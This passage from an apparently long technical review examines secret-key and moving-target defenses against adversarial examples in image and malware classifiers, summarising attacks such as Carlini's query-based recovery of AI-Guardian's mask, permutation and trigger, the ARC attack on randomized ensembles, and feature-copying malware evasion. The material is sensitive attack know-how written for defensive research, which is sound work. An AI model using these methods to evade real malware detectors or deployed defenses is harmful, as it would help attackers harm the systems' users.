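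$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big[f(t(x))\big]$$

An image that fools $f$ without the trigger should fail against $g$, because stamping the trigger on the input changes how the network responds. The designers also used some adversarial training. They assumed the attacker had $f$, which anyone could use without protection, and argued that the trigger was safe because it stayed on the server.

In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered all three parts of the key without breaking into the server. The attack used the public network and the scores that the protected system returned for images the attacker chose.

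**The mask.** The system replaces the pixels that the mask hides, so changing them can't affect the scores. Carlini first submits a completely black image, then a series of black images with one pixel lit in each. If the scores are exactly the same as for the black image, the mask hides the lit pixel. This takes $WH+1$ queries for an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high. Handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels have $2^{784}$ possible masks, and the attack finds the right one in 785 queries.

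Recovering the permutation needs no queries to the protected system. The network has learned to switch from $y$ to its code label $P[y]$ when the stamp is present, so it is much easier to switch its output from $y$ to $P[y]$ than to any other label. For each pair of digits, Carlini searches for a single change that makes the public network classify pictures of one digit as the other. The search stops after ten steps, so only the easy switches succeed. The easiest target for each digit is its code label.

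**The pattern.** Once the attacker knows $M$ and $P$, only the replacement values are missing. The attacker guesses a pattern $Z'$, runs the public network with it, and compares the scores with those that the protected system gave for the same images:

$$\min_{Z'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big\|\,g(x) - P^{-1}\big[f(M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z')\big]\Big\|$$

Here $g(x)$ is the vector of recorded scores. The attacker has the public network's weights, so they can adjust $Z'$ by gradient descent. Each answer contains ten scores, so about 78 answers provide enough information for a 784-pixel pattern. The answers already collected for the mask are enough.

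Carlini tested each step on 100 protected networks trained with random secrets, and the attack recovered every mask, permutation and pattern exactly. With all three, an attacker has a complete private copy of the defense and can run projected gradient descent (PGD) through it. Carlini also attacked the network that the designers had released, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network gave 92 percent of the altered images the wrong label the attacker had chosen, and it classified none of the altered images correctly. Carlini reports that robustness fell from a claimed 98 percent to 8 percent, where the 8 percent are apparently the images that did not get the chosen label.

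### Warning signs in the original tests

Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because its published results looked impossible, which suggested that the attacks used to test it were not working properly. The designers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 30 percent of the time even when they could change each pixel by twice its full range, which is enough to replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8. Replacing the central 90 percent of the image worked less than 15 percent of the time, although this leaves hardly any of the original digit. Some attacks also became less successful as the budget grew, including one that succeeded 20 percent of the time with a budget of 0.75 but less than 10 percent with a budget of 1.

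The designers also hadn't tried to extract the secret, though the whole defense depended on it. They hadn't defined the set of possible keys either, and instead advised users to try different patterns. Without a defined set, a defender has no mechanical way to pick a new key, and an evaluator can't test the defense over many keys.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, wrote all the attack code from Carlini's instructions. Carlini devised the attack and thought writing the code by hand would have been faster, but a defender still can't count on the programming work to deter attackers.

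### Would hiding the scores have saved it?

AI-Guardian's designers acknowledged that the attack works against their defense. In their reply, they pointed out that the attack needs confidence scores, which a company can withhold, and that other kinds of trigger have larger key spaces.

Withholding the scores would stop the mask attack in its published form, since lighting one pixel of a black image will rarely change the label. But Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini identified hidden cropping from labels alone, by scribbling on the part they thought the system discarded. AI-Guardian's mask also discards part of the image, so a similar test should work. The attacker could scribble on a block of pixels at once, and examine smaller blocks whenever the label changed. This would probably take many more than 785 queries, because an unchanged label is only weak evidence that a pixel is hidden. Carlini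 doesn't report a label-only attack, so the actual number is unknown.

The designers' threat model had allowed the attacker to see the scores, so their reply changes the claim on this point. It also doesn't protect the permutation, which Carlini found using only the public network. Carlini mentions another attack that needed no queries, but left it out of the main paper because it worked less well. The network has to recognize the trigger, so its weights contain information about the trigger even if the server reveals nothing.

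A larger key space wouldn't help by itself, since Carlini didn't find the mask by guessing. A different kind of trigger might help if it mixed the pixels so that an attacker couldn't test them separately. The designers would still have to show that an attacker with the public network couldn't find the trigger by gradient descent.

### Traps that attract the attacker

An earlier defense, proposed by Shawn Shan and colleagues in 2020, trains a network to give a certain label whenever a secret pattern appears in the image. An attacker who searches for a small change that produces this label will tend to find something similar to the pattern, because the training has made that an unusually easy way to get the label. The defender records the network's internal activity when the pattern is present and rejects any image that produces similar activity. Shan and colleagues called these patterns trapdoors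 and compared the method to a honeypot, a decoy computer that security teams set up to attract intruders.

Carlini broke the basic version the same year. The attack reduced the detection rate for adversarial images to zero without making larger changes to the images. It also reduced the area under the curve to 0.02. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, and guessing would give 0.5. Carlini called this a partial break because Shan and colleagues amended the defense in response before their paper appeared.

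A trapdoor is hard to keep secret from someone who has the network, because it works only if attacks lead to it. An attacker can run an ordinary attack, see what change it finds, and then search for another change that produces different internal activity. The attack on AI-Guardian's permutation also relied on this, using a ten-step search that led directly to the planted label.

### Detectors that differ from one copy to the next

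Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019), in *The Taboo Trap*, also monitor a network's internal activity, but without planting a trigger. They set limits on the values some of the network's neurons may produce, then retrain the network so that ordinary images stay within them. An image that pushes any of these neurons outside its limits raises an alarm. Adversarial images often do this because the attacker's change drives the network into unusual states. The check only compares numbers, so it needs little enough computation to run on small battery-powered devices.

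The limits serve as the key. Citing Kerckhoffs, Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could use one set of limits for its consumer product and another for its industrial product, so that attacks developed on the first would fail on the second. They trained three versions of a small digit classifier, each with a different set of limits. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that each version detected. False alarms on ordinary images stayed below 1 percent.

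| Permitted values | Single-step attack | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a threshold set separately for each layer | 94 | 94 | 1 |
| Between 0 and 1, first layer only | 97 | 92 | 12 |
| 0 to 1, 2 to 3, or 4 to 5, all layers | 98 | 61 | 6 |

The single-step attack could change each pixel by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that works, and all three versions of the detector missed nearly all of its images, even though the attack did not try to avoid detection. Shumailov and colleagues accept that attacks which refine an image over many steps can break the defense. They aim to stop attacks that need little computation and could be used on a large scale, and the results support that more modest aim.

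The results don't show that the limits work as a key. The researchers expected that attackers might work out the limits by submitting various inputs, and recommended changing the key in response, but they didn't try to extract it or test whether images made for one version fool another. An attacker who takes the network out of a device may not need many guesses, because the training that makes the detector work also leaves traces of the key in the network. Ordinary images almost never exceed the limits, so the attacker can run some through the network and note the range of values at each neuron. In the version with three permitted ranges, the values should fall into three groups with gaps between them.

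*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018) puts the key at the classifier's output. The network produces a string of binary values instead of a score for each of the ten digits. Each digit has its own randomly chosen string, and the table of strings is the key. If the output for an image matches none of them, the system rejects the image as adversarial. Each position in the string divides the ten digits into two groups in one of 511 possible ways, so a long string allows a very large number of keys.

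The keyed network classified 98.62 percent of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 99.25 percent for the original network. It rejected or correctly classified 94 to 99 percent of images that three attacks had altered to fool the original network. The system detected more attacks with longer strings, and with strings of more than 40 positions it detected over 97 percent of the images from each attack. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell slightly as the strings grew, from 98.7 percent with 5 positions to 97.7 percent with 60.

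Zhao and colleagues argue that attacks don't transfer because the keyed network has learned to divide up images differently. They gave 10,000 images of random noise to the original network and several others. Three ordinary networks with different designs agreed with the original on 3,763 to 5,748 images, and the keyed network agreed on none. A network that picked one of ten digits at random would agree on about 1,000, so the keyed network must have rejected nearly all the noise. Rejecting noise is sensible, but it doesn't show how the network divides up real digits, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

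The researchers didn't try to recover the table. If the system returned the raw binary values, an attacker could recover the table with ten queries, however long the strings were, by submitting one clear picture of each digit and reading off its string. The defense therefore depends on the system returning only the final digit or a rejection.

Even then, the attacker may not need the table. Zhao and colleagues allow the attacker to know every weight except those in the last, keyed layer. Such an attacker could alter a picture of a 3 until the earlier layers respond to it almost as they do to a picture of an 8. The last layer would then receive nearly the same input as for a real 8 and produce the string for 8, without the attacker needing to know that string. The published tests used only images prepared on the original network, so they don't measure how well this would work.

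### What makes a key easy to extract

The KIDS key and AI-Guardian's mask were easy to extract because an attacker could test their parts separately. Suppose a key has $n$ bits and the attacker can check $b$ of them at a time, independently of the rest. Trying every possibility for each part takes at most

$$\frac{n}{b}\,\big(2^b-1\big)$$

tests. For AI-Guardian's 784-bit mask, with $b=1$, that is 784 tests, plus the black image for comparison. If an attacker had to get 16 bits right before seeing any effect, the number would rise to about 3.2 million. With 56 bits it would be about $10^{18}$. In a good cipher, $b$ equals $n$. A designer who wants a stronger key should therefore try to make its parts depend on each other before making it longer.

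Exact scores make each test more informative because they show whether a pixel had any effect, while a label shows only whether the effect was large enough to change the predicted class. Returning only labels is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the key stays secret. With ten possible labels, each answer can carry up to 3.3 bits, so about 240 answers could in principle leak 784 bits. A real attack would need far more answers, and the number depends on how well the attacker chooses the images.

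An attacker who has an undefended version of the model can do much of the key recovery offline. AI-Guardian's public network revealed the permutation directly and let the attacker test guesses about the pattern without querying the server. Keeping that network private would make both steps much harder, though the mask would still be exposed. The defense would then depend on keeping the network's weights secret, and an attacker may be able to imitate or steal them.

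Replacing the key regularly would help only if the defender could replace it faster than an attacker could recover it. At a thousand queries a second, an attacker can find AI-Guardian's mask in less than a second, but the defender has to train a new network for every new trigger.

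## Does switching among several models help?

If every new key requires a new network, a defender could train several networks in advance and switch among them. Security engineers call this a moving-target defense. Operating systems use the same idea when they load parts of a program at random memory addresses. For classifiers, such a defense has a pool of models, a rule that picks one for each query, and often a schedule for replacing the pool.

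The choice of model is a very small secret key. Ten equally likely models give about 3.3 bits, so an attacker who guesses will be right one time in ten. Switching can help only if an attack on one model tends to fail on the others.

### What a coin toss is worth

Suppose a defender has two models, and an attack tuned to either one succeeds 90 percent of the time on that model and 30 percent of the time on the other. If the defender always uses the same model and the attacker knows which, the attack succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the defender picks a model by coin toss for each query, the attack succeeds 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 percent of the time, so switching seems to lower the success rate by 30 percentage points.

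But the attacker can also look for a single input that fools both models. Such an attack will usually succeed less often on each model than one made for that model alone, because it has to fool both within the same perturbation budget. If it succeeds 75 percent of the time on each model, the attacker will use it, and switching lowers the attacker's success rate by 15 percentage points instead of 30.

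In general, let $e_{n,u}$ be the success rate of attack $u$ on model $n$, and $x_n$ the probability that the defender uses model $n$. The defender wants the odds that make the attacker's best attack as weak as possible:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{u}\ \sum_n x_n\, e_{n,u}$$

The attacker in this formula already knows the odds, so the defender can publish them along with everything else about the method and hide only the outcome of each toss, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. But the result depends on the list of attacks. A defender who leaves out the input that fools both models will wrongly calculate 60 percent.

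### Choosing the odds

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) sets the odds of using each network with a Stackelberg game. The defender moves first by fixing the odds, and the attacker, who may have learned them by watching the system, responds with the best attack. The defender also cares about honest users, so the calculation weighs accuracy under attack against accuracy on clean inputs according to how common attacks are. If there are no attacks, the system always uses its most accurate network.

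The experiment used handwritten digits, three networks of different designs, and a single-step attack tuned to each network. The table gives the percentage of attacked images each network misclassified and the switching results calculated from those percentages.

| Network | Attack tuned to convolutional | Attack tuned to perceptron | Attack tuned to recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4 | 52.5 | 25.4 |
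| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6 | 98.0 | 61.9 |
| Recurrent | 64.3 | 75.9 | 90.4 |
| Switching with equal odds | 72.1 | 75.5 | 59.2 |
| Switching with MTDeep's odds | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

MTDeep uses the recurrent network for 66.5 percent of queries, the convolutional one for 27.4 percent and the perceptron for 6.1 percent. At these rates, all three attacks are equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. The best single network would misclassify 88.4 percent of images under its worst attack. Switching lowers that error rate by about 18 percentage points, but the system still misclassifies most attacked images.

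On ImageNet, the researchers tested switching among six well-known networks against universal perturbations. Each perturbation is a single pattern that fools one network on most pictures. Accuracy under the worst attack was 42 percent with switching and at most 22 percent for any network alone.

Switching among models can be worse than using one model if the odds of choosing each are poorly set. When the researchers adversarially trained the three digit-recognition networks and added a stronger attack, choosing among the networks with equal odds led to errors on about 23 percent of attacked images, compared with 20 percent for the convolutional network alone. By their figures, the best odds would have reduced this to about 16 percent, although they tested the stronger attack on only 20 images.

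To measure how much a pool can gain from switching, Sengupta and colleagues defined its differential immunity. For each attack $u$, let $a_u$ be its lowest success rate on any model in the pool and $b_u$ its highest, both in percent. The differential immunity is then

$$\delta = 1 - \max_u \frac{a_u}{b_u + 1}$$

The measure is 1 if every attack leaves at least one model unaffected, and close to 0 if some powerful attack works equally well on all of them. The two single-model attacks in the coin-toss example give 0.67. The real pools scored only 0.29 for digits and 0.34 for ImageNet, even though they combined quite different networks.

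The attacker in these experiments knew every network in the pool but used only attacks tuned to one network at a time. MTDeep's guarantee covers only the attacks on its list, so an image tuned to all three digit networks could well succeed more than 71 percent of the time.

### When the averaged attack fails

Switching has some theoretical support. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who prefers smaller changes to the input. They paired an arbitrary classifier with a second one, trained to do as well as possible against the best attack on the first. They proved that, under certain conditions, a random mixture of the two withstands its own best attack better than the first classifier alone withstands its best attack, provided the system uses the first one often enough. On CIFAR-10, pairs of networks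 they trained in roughly this way had about 15 percentage points more robust accuracy than a single adversarially trained network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that this gain came from a weak test. The attacker had used projected gradient descent (PGD) on the average loss of the two networks, which is the usual way to attack a randomized defense. With only two networks, the attacker could compute the average exactly. But the change to the input that raises the average loss most may not fool either network.

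Suppose lowering one pixel value by 1 fools the first classifier, and lowering another by 1 fools the second. The attacker can make a total change (the root of the summed squares) of at most 1.1. Following the gradient of the average loss lowers both values equally, by at most about 0.78 each, which fools neither classifier. Lowering only the first value, by the full 1.1, fools the first classifier and therefore succeeds on half of all queries.

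Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the system uses most. For each classifier, it finds the most efficient direction for fooling it, adds a step in that direction to the current change, and rescales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the new change unless doing so would raise the system's average accuracy. They proved that, for linear classifiers, ARC always finds a harmful change if one exists, while PGD on the average loss may not.

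Under ARC, the trained pairs did worse than a single adversarially trained network for all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that a better mixture exists, not that this training method will find it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also warn that training models to have dissimilar gradients can make a random ensemble look stronger than it is. This warning applies to DRIFT, which trains four filters to have conflicting gradients and was tested by averaging over them. Even an exact average over the four filters might miss images that fool one of them. If an attacker has the weights and can fool each model separately, a pool of $M$ equally likely models will fail on at least one query in $M$.

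### Replacing the whole pool

A fixed pool gives the attacker time to study it. Morphence, which Abderrahmen Amich and Birhanu Eshete introduced in 2021, therefore discards its models after a set number of queries. It builds each pool from one base model:

1. Make ten copies of the base model and add random noise to the weights of each.
2. Retrain each copy on its own version of the training pictures, for example shifted or rotated, until it is nearly as accurate as the base model.
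3. Train some of the copies further on adversarial images.
4. Answer each query with whichever copy is most confident. After 1,000 queries, switch to a new pool prepared in advance.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) added a detector that sends unusual-looking images to the adversarially trained copies and ordinary images to the others. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with nine of the ten copies adversarially trained and the detector at its stricter setting. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

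| Attack | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40.9 | 44.7 |
| PGD | 10.1 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 52.0 |
| SPSA (queries only) | 39.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 75.1 |

The original Morphence did no better against PGD than an undefended model because of its selection rule. A model fooled by an attack is often very confident in its wrong answer, and nearly all the PGD images went to copies without adversarial training.

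Amich and colleagues describe their PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks as white-box, but the attacker had the base model's weights, not the pool's. The attacks on Morphence were therefore transfer attacks from an undefended substitute, and they did not take the detector into account. An attacker who had read the paper could build a similar pool, prepare images that fool every model in it, and keep those images ordinary enough to avoid the detector.

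The researchers also tested whether renewing the pool makes old attacks useless. They used SPSA to attack the first pool and then tried the successful images on four later pools. On handwritten digits, 87 percent of these images no longer worked, but on CIFAR-10 only 21 percent stopped working. The pools all descend from the same base model, and the noise and retraining evidently don't make them different enough.

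Renewing the pool can also take a lot of compute. Suppose a service answers ten queries a second, replaces its pool of ten models after every 1,000 queries, and needs an hour to train a pool. It would need a new pool every 100 seconds, so it would have to train 36 pools, or 360 models, every hour. An attacker could force it to train even more by flooding it with queries.

### Switching among malware detectors

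Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, applied switching to malware detection, where attackers can't alter a file freely because it still has to run. They represent each program by thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether it contacts a certain network address. StratDef starts with many candidate models, including neural networks, decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, some of them adversarially trained. It scores each candidate on accuracy and false alarms at different levels of attack, then keeps either the five best or the best of each type.

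StratDef can set each model's probability of being used by solving a game like MTDeep's, by treating all models equally, or by ranking the models by score and making each probability proportional to rank. Under the ranking method with five models, the best would answer a third of queries and the worst would answer one in fifteen.

When every input was adversarial and came from the strongest attacker, StratDef was up to 52.6 percent accurate on Android programs and 100 percent accurate on Windows programs. Undefended neural networks and support vector machines scored 7 and 2 percent on the Android programs. However, the best single models with heavy adversarial training also exceeded 50 percent on Android and 90 percent on Windows. Switching therefore added little protection beyond adversarial training, though it meant the defender didn't have to pick one model.

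Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, attacked StratDef, MTDeep, Morphence and an earlier defense called DeepMTD. In their transfer attack, they trained four substitute models of different types on the target's outputs. They submitted an altered program only if it fooled at least three of the four, much as the attacker in the coin-toss example looks for an input that works on both models. Their query attack copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the detector classified it as harmless. The table gives evasion rates in percent, averaged over the defenses tested, with the highest rate in parentheses. The averages include some defenses that don't switch models, and the transfer averages also include simpler attacks with neural-network substitutes.

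| Attack | Android (older programs) | Windows | Android (2017–2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 56 (96.3) | 12.9 (42.3) | 50.3 (96.1) |
| Query, features in random order | 72 (99) | 69 (91) | 90.3 (100) |
| Query, most common harmless features first | 84.6 (99) | 91 (94) | 79.6 (100) |

The transfer figures count only programs that had already fooled the substitutes, so they overstate how many malicious programs an attacker could get through. The query attacks are more worrying, because with random features they beat most defenses in fewer than 150 queries.

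Some of the moving target defenses hardly changed. For this task, the solution to MTDeep's game was to use a single model, because that model was strong enough that mixing in others would only have hurt. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle. Morphence gives the same answer to the same input until it replaces its pool of models. When a program got past one of these three defenses, it got past the same defense again in all 100 repeat attempts. Against StratDef, repeat attempts with the transfer attack succeeded 95 percent of the time on the older Android programs, 65 percent on the newer ones and 53 percent on Windows programs.

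StratDef held up better than the others in several tests. The transfer attack evaded it less than 1 percent of the time on the newer Android programs, and the random query attack evaded it about 20 percent of the time on the older ones. But the query attack worked much better than the transfer attack on the newer programs, and the version of it that tried common features first often evaded StratDef. Rashid and Such designed StratDef, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

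Rashid and Such also showed that an attacker can discover Morphence's renewal schedule by submitting one file up to 10,000 times and noting when the answer changes. The answer changed at multiples of about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish a query attack before the next renewal. They advise designers to assume that such settings will leak, to use models of very different types, and to renew them at times that don't depend on users' queries. They also recommend monitoring for query attacks, since switching models doesn't detect them.

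### A different key for every copy

Instead of switching among several models on one server, a manufacturer can give each product a model with its own key, as in the keyed vision transformers of MaungMaung and colleagues. Images made to fool a cheap home camera then might not fool the camera in a bank vault.

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) cite Kerckhoffs in *Sitatapatra*, which describes a system for stopping an attack on one device from spreading to others. They accept that an attacker with access to a device can fool that device, and aim only to prevent the spread. The key sets random scaling factors inside the network, which are meant to make the gradients of different copies diverge. It also defines a rule, such as $2x^2+3x+5<6$, for the output $x$ of each neuron. An image that breaks the rule raises an alarm, as in the Taboo Trap.

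They prepared attacks on a copy of the model with one key and tested them on a copy with a different key. The table gives results in percent for their largest CIFAR-10 network, which was more than 90 percent accurate on clean images.

| Attack | Accuracy of attacked copy | Accuracy of second copy | Detected by second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, change of 0.05 | 30.2 | 44.7 | 0.8 |
| Single step, change of 0.15 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 93.0 |
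| PGD, 50 steps | 7.4 | 60.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepFool | 3.8 | 77.3 | 7.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.7 | 20.6 | 95.5 |

Small changes often failed to transfer, and the detector caught most of the large ones, but some medium-sized changes transferred and were rarely detected. A single-step change of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps out of 255, made the second copy misclassify more than half the images, and the detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of them.

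The choice of keys matters too. In a smaller digit network, images made for a copy with the rule $2x^2+4x+5<6$ worked almost as well on a copy with $2x^2+3x+5<6$. Neurons in these networks never produce negative values, so the first rule forbids outputs above about 0.22 and the second forbids outputs above about 0.28, which is nearly the same limit. The number of possible formulas is therefore a poor guide to how many devices the system can protect from one another.

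Distinct keys can help a manufacturer identify which copy an attacker used. A simple classifier, given adversarial images made on four differently keyed copies, identified the source copy 72 percent of the time for single-step attacks and 40 percent of the time when three kinds of attack were mixed. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

Each device needed at most 7.5 percent more computation, but every key requires its own training. Shumailov and colleagues consider a separate key for every cheap unit impractical. They suggest one for each bank that buys cameras, and perhaps several dozen for a mass-market product. With only a few dozen keys, an attacker might buy several cameras and look for an image that fools them all. Such an image would probably be more likely to fool another camera too, but the tests used only images prepared on a single copy.

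### Should a company reveal that it has a defense?

The smallest possible pool has one ordinary model and one trained to resist adversarial examples. Fenaux and colleagues asked whether a company should say which kind it uses. Attackers do better when their substitute model is the same kind as the target, so secrecy could help. To measure how much, they compared two games. In the first, both sides choose at the same time, so the attacker doesn't know whether the target has a defense. In the second, the defender announces its choice before the attacker chooses.

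For one attack on ImageNet, called VNI-FGSM, these were the average percentages of images that the target misclassified:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the company announces that its model has a defense, the attacker uses a defended substitute and the error rate is 36.41 percent. If it keeps quiet, its best strategy is to use an undefended model 21.5 percent of the time. The attacker then can't be sure which substitute to use, and the error rate falls by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07 percent.

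Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

The company could get even this small benefit with a public policy. In the second game, Fenaux and colleagues allowed the defender to announce only a definite choice. MTDeep's defender can commit to odds instead, and a company could do the same by announcing that it uses an undefended model 21.5 percent of the time. The error rate would still be 36.07 percent, because neither substitute would give the attacker an advantage. The company would only have to keep each random choice secret.

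Tests that use only undefended substitutes, like the gradient attacks on Morphence, can make a defense look much stronger than it is. In the study's CIFAR-10 tests, the best attack from an undefended substitute lowered the accuracy of defended models by 4.6 points, while the best attack from a defended substitute lowered it by 17.2.

Fenaux and colleagues excluded attackers who can query the target, reasoning that companies can limit the number of queries. Judging by their figures, the limit would probably have to be very strict to hide whether a model has a defense. On CIFAR-10, VNI-FGSM images made on an undefended substitute model fooled undefended targets about 86 percent of the time and defended ones about 16 percent of the time. An attacker who submitted five such images to a typical model and went by the majority result would correctly determine whether it had a defense about 97 percent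 of the time.

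## Can it be proved that a secret key makes a classifier more robust?

Most of the evidence for keyed defenses comes from experiments, and later attacks have overturned much of it. Cryptographers prefer to prove that anyone who can break a system can also solve a problem they believe is infeasible. Such proofs exist for a much simpler kind of classifier, one that decides whether an item is on a list.

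### A list protected by a key

A Bloom filter stores a list compactly as a row of bits, all 0 at first. Several hash functions assign each possible item a few positions in the row. To add an item, the filter sets the bits at its positions to 1, and to check an item, it tests whether all of those bits are 1. The filter never rejects an item on the list, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because other items have set the same bits. Allowing these errors saves memory. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an ideal filter needs only about 10 bits per item, however long the items are.

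That error rate assumes that nobody chooses items by studying the filter's answers. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) considers an attacker who does. If a mail system keeps its approved senders in a Bloom filter, a spammer can open some accounts, see which ones get through, and perhaps work out many other addresses that will. False positives can also make lookups in Meta's database RocksDB up to eight times slower, according to *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024).

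In Naor and Yogev's formal game, the attacker chooses the list, submits items one at a time, sees each answer, and then names a new item. The attacker wins if the filter wrongly accepts it. A filter is secure if no efficient attacker can win more often than the ordinary error rate $\varepsilon$.

Their solution is to scramble every item with a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed rearrangement of all possible items that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Cryptographers believe that the standard cipher AES has this property. The system draws a key $K$, stores $P_K(x)$ in the filter $B$ instead of each item $x$, and answers queries with

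$$B'(x) = B\big(P_K(x)\big).$$

The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the scrambling is truly random. A new item then becomes a random one, unrelated to any earlier answer, so the filter accepts it with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
2. Suppose an attacker does noticeably better against the real system. The attacker's success then distinguishes the real scrambling from a random one, so anyone could use this attacker to break the cipher.

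The key adds perhaps 128 bits of memory, and the AES version runs about as fast as an ordinary filter. The guarantee still holds if the attacker obtains the filter's entire memory except the key. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) notes that later work expanded the proof to make this clearer. The design therefore follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely, with a public method and a short key that the defender can replace by rebuilding the filter from the list.

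Naor and Yogev also proved that a filter that saves memory can resist efficient attackers only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without them, an attacker could learn from the filter's answers how it will respond to new items. The result still holds if the system switches to a second filter at a random moment, so a moving-target defense doesn't remove the need for cryptography.

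A learned Bloom filter is closer to the classifiers that people attack in practice. A trained model first estimates whether an item is on a list, and a small backup filter checks only the items that the model rejects. Almashaqbeh and colleagues explain that securing the backup filter is not enough, because an attacker can alter an item's features until the model accepts it, so the item never reaches the filter. Their provably secure designs build on a variant in which the model sorts items into groups and each group has its own filter. The security proofs rely on the cryptography, which doesn't make the model itself harder to fool.

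### Why the same method fails for images

If a defender applied a pseudorandom permutation to whole images before training and classification, two images that differ in one pixel would become unrelated strings of bits. This doesn't matter for a Bloom filter, which looks for exact matches, but an image classifier has to recognize new images by their similarity to the ones it was trained on.

Applied to a classifier, the proof for Bloom filters implies that strong scrambling would make the classifier useless. If the scrambling were truly random, the scrambled form of a new picture would contain no information about its class, and a classifier could do no better than always naming the most common class. A classifier that did noticeably better with a real cipher would have broken the cipher. A useful transformation therefore has to preserve some similarity between pictures, which an attacker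 may be able to exploit. Block shuffling preserves much of this similarity. Shuffling the whole picture reduces accuracy far more, but still preserves the size of every change made to the picture.

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved related limits for schemes that encode private training data so that others can train on it. Encoding every picture as zeros would hide all the data, but a model could learn nothing from it. If a model trained on the encoded data is at least 51 percent accurate on ordinary data, then under mild conditions an attacker can construct two datasets that differ in a single example and tell their encodings apart slightly more often than chance.

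Carlini and colleagues also broke InstaHide, a prize-winning scheme that blends several pictures and randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. Its designers had published 5,000 encodings of 100 private pictures as a challenge, and the attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. It undid the secret sign flips by taking the absolute value of each pixel.

These theorems concern privacy, so they don't rule out a useful key for image classifiers. A transformation that reveals some similarity might still hinder an attacker, but a proof would have to rely on something other than hiding the picture completely.

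### Adversarial examples that nobody can find

A cipher with a short key is secure only because trying every key takes too long. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a task for which a classifier can be secure in the same sense, in that adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

The task uses digital signatures. A signer uses a private signing key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. Garg and colleagues start from any classification problem and any classifier $h$ for it, however fragile, and turn each example into a new one:

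1. Take an input $x$ and generate a fresh pair of keys for it.
2. Use the signing key to compute a signature $\sigma$ for $x$. The attacker never receives the signing key.
3. Write the verification key in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key after many bits have changed.
4. Combine $x$, $\sigma$ and the encoded verification key into one input with the same label as before.

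The new classifier recovers the verification key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns $h(x)$, and otherwise it rejects the input as tampered with.

The attacker may change only a limited number of bits. Changing the signature alone doesn't help, because the classifier will either reject the input or give the same answer as before. Changing $x$ requires a new signature, which the attacker can't produce without the secret key. The attacker could generate a new pair of keys and sign the altered input with it, but would then need to replace the encoded verification key, and the code ensures that this takes more bit changes than the attacker is allowed. In the simplest such code, which repeats every bit 101 times and takes a majority vote, changing one bit of the key means flipping 51 copies.

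Garg and colleagues proved that no efficient attacker can raise the error rate noticeably above that of $h$ on unaltered inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still find an $x'$ that fools $h$ and then try every possible signature until one is valid. They also proved that a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers can exist only if some computational problems are hard on average, so the protection, as with Bloom filters, has to come from the kind of hardness that cryptography uses.

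The classifier in this construction contains no secret. Only the process that creates the examples uses the signing keys, and ordinary photographs don't come with signatures. If cameras signed their pictures, a signature check could detect later tampering without the classifier, but not a sticker that someone put on a road sign before the camera took the picture. Garg and colleagues also built a task whose classifier never has to reject an input, but that method can't be wrapped around an arbitrary problem. They left open whether anything similar is possible for a practical problem such as image classification.

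### A public model and a private string

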